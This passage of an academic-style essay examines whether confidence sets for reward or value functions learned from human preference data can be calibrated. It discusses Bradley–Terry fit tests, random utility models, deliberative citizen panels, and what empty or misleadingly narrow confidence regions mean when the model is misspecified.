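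Coverage of a latent reward depends on a choice model. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a true reward function exists, up to a constant, and a confidence region can contain it with probability $1-\alpha$. With real people, the developer can only test whether the model fits their choices. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops such a test and warns that if the data violate the model's assumptions, its guarantees cannot be trusted.

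*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) tests the weaker assumption that people choose rationally but may have different utility functions. If everyone strictly ranks three options, each person can hold at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so the shares of people holding each preference can add up to at most 200%. The population with 60% ranking A, B, C and 40% ranking B, C, A just passes, because its shares of 60%, 100% and 40% add up to exactly 200%, but no single Bradley–Terry reward function fits it. A population can therefore pass this test without having a single reward function for an uncertainty set to contain.

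There are no held-out cases of what people ought to want or would endorse on reflection, so a coverage statement about these would need a further assumption about how recorded judgements relate to reflective ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists signs that an answer reflects a real preference: it stays the same over time and under equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits their related attitudes. Researchers can check all of these, but a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass consistency checks even if the question was about emotional support. A person can also hold a stable preference for years and still give it up after learning more.

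### Can a value set be calibrated?

Supporters of calibration can replace reflection with a procedure. A developer draws panels of citizens at random, gives them evidence and time to deliberate, and records their verdicts. The developer then uses some of these verdicts as held-out data to calibrate a set meant to contain the next panel's verdict. Random selection makes the panels exchangeable if the cases they judge are exchangeable too. At $\epsilon = 10\%$, nine held-out panels are enough for a finite threshold. Stutz and colleagues do much the same with dermatologists. A considered verdict is probably closer than a quick click to what people would endorse on reflection, and a critic who rejects it as a reference has to propose a better one.

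Supporters can also point out that people's judgements rule out some value functions even if no true one exists. In the example with three answers, everyone prefers B to C, so a reward function that puts C far above B describes these people badly, and a test will reject it.

The opposing case is that the result depends on who is on the panel. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A panel of low-income students and a panel of the chatbot's typical customers might each produce a set with 90% coverage, yet the two sets might not overlap. Larger samples would not resolve the conflict. Choosing who sits on the panel, what evidence they see and whether a majority is enough requires value judgements, and the coverage level does not measure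 whether those judgements are right.

A second objection is that coverage assumes some value function in the class generated the judgements. The level $1-\alpha$ is the probability that a region contains that function, so if there is no such function, a claim of 95% confidence is meaningless. We can say only that if some function in the class had generated the judgements, the test would have rejected it with probability at most $\alpha$.

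This objection holds for latent rewards and reflective values, but not for panels, whose verdicts exist and can be checked. Panels make calibration possible, but only for forecasts of their verdicts. Further panels of the same kind cannot show how close those verdicts are to what people ought to want. The argument for rejecting bad value functions holds despite both objections because it does not require a true value function.

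### When no value function fits

A test can also reject every value function in the class, which leaves an empty confidence region. For the same three answers, let the region contain every list of rewards whose predicted shares pass a chi-squared test against the observed shares. With three pairs and $\alpha = 10\%$, the threshold is 6.25. Suppose people compare each pair 15 times, and A beats B in 60% of cases, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C every time. Even the best-fitting list of rewards has a test statistic of 7.2, so the region is empty.

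The empty region indicates that the data are inconsistent with the whole model, unless the sample is among the unlucky 10%. *Identification robust inference for moments based analysis* (2021) notes in another setting that a statistic used to build such a region also tests the model. People need not be confused for the region to be empty. In the example, everyone has a clear ranking, but the model wrongly assumes that they share one reward function.

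Disagreement does not always produce an empty region. If people compare only A and B, some reward gap fits any split perfectly, even one between two firmly opposed groups.

A region that is almost empty can be more misleading, because a worse fit makes the result look more precise until the region disappears. With ten comparisons of each pair in the same proportions, the best statistic is 4.8, and the region allows B's lead over A to be anything from −0.44 to 0.79. If B and C had instead won five comparisons each, one reward function would fit perfectly, and the range would be about twice as wide, from −1.66 to 0.85. The threshold is only approximate for such small samples.

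Gelman (2011) objects to the method for this reason in *Why it doesn't make sense in general to form confidence intervals by inverting hypothesis tests*. Stoye (2020) considers a misleadingly small region arguably worse than an empty one in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*. A developer with a small value set should therefore check how well the set's best member fits before treating the set's size as a sign of precision.

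A set centred on a best fit is never empty, because it always contains that fit. This applies to the ellipsoid of reward weights and to the Wasserstein ball around fitted rewards. The ellipsoid's width does not reflect how badly the model fits. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) describes the same property in its confidence sets.

If the model is wrong, such a set can at best cover the "pseudo-true" value, which is the value that would fit best with unlimited data. Stoye builds an interval that covers this value and is never empty, but cautions that its practical relevance may be unclear. For the three answers, the pseudo-true value is a lead of about 0.3 for B, and more comparisons will only make the developer more confident in that number.

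When a region is empty, one can report how far the assumptions must be relaxed before something fits. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes such a proposal by Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier. The café owner's contradictory answers are a simple case, since the set of weights stopped being empty once the total margin for error reached 1. For the three answers, two reward functions, one for the 60% and one for the 40%, are enough to explain every choice, but they do not determine how much weight each group should have in the decision.
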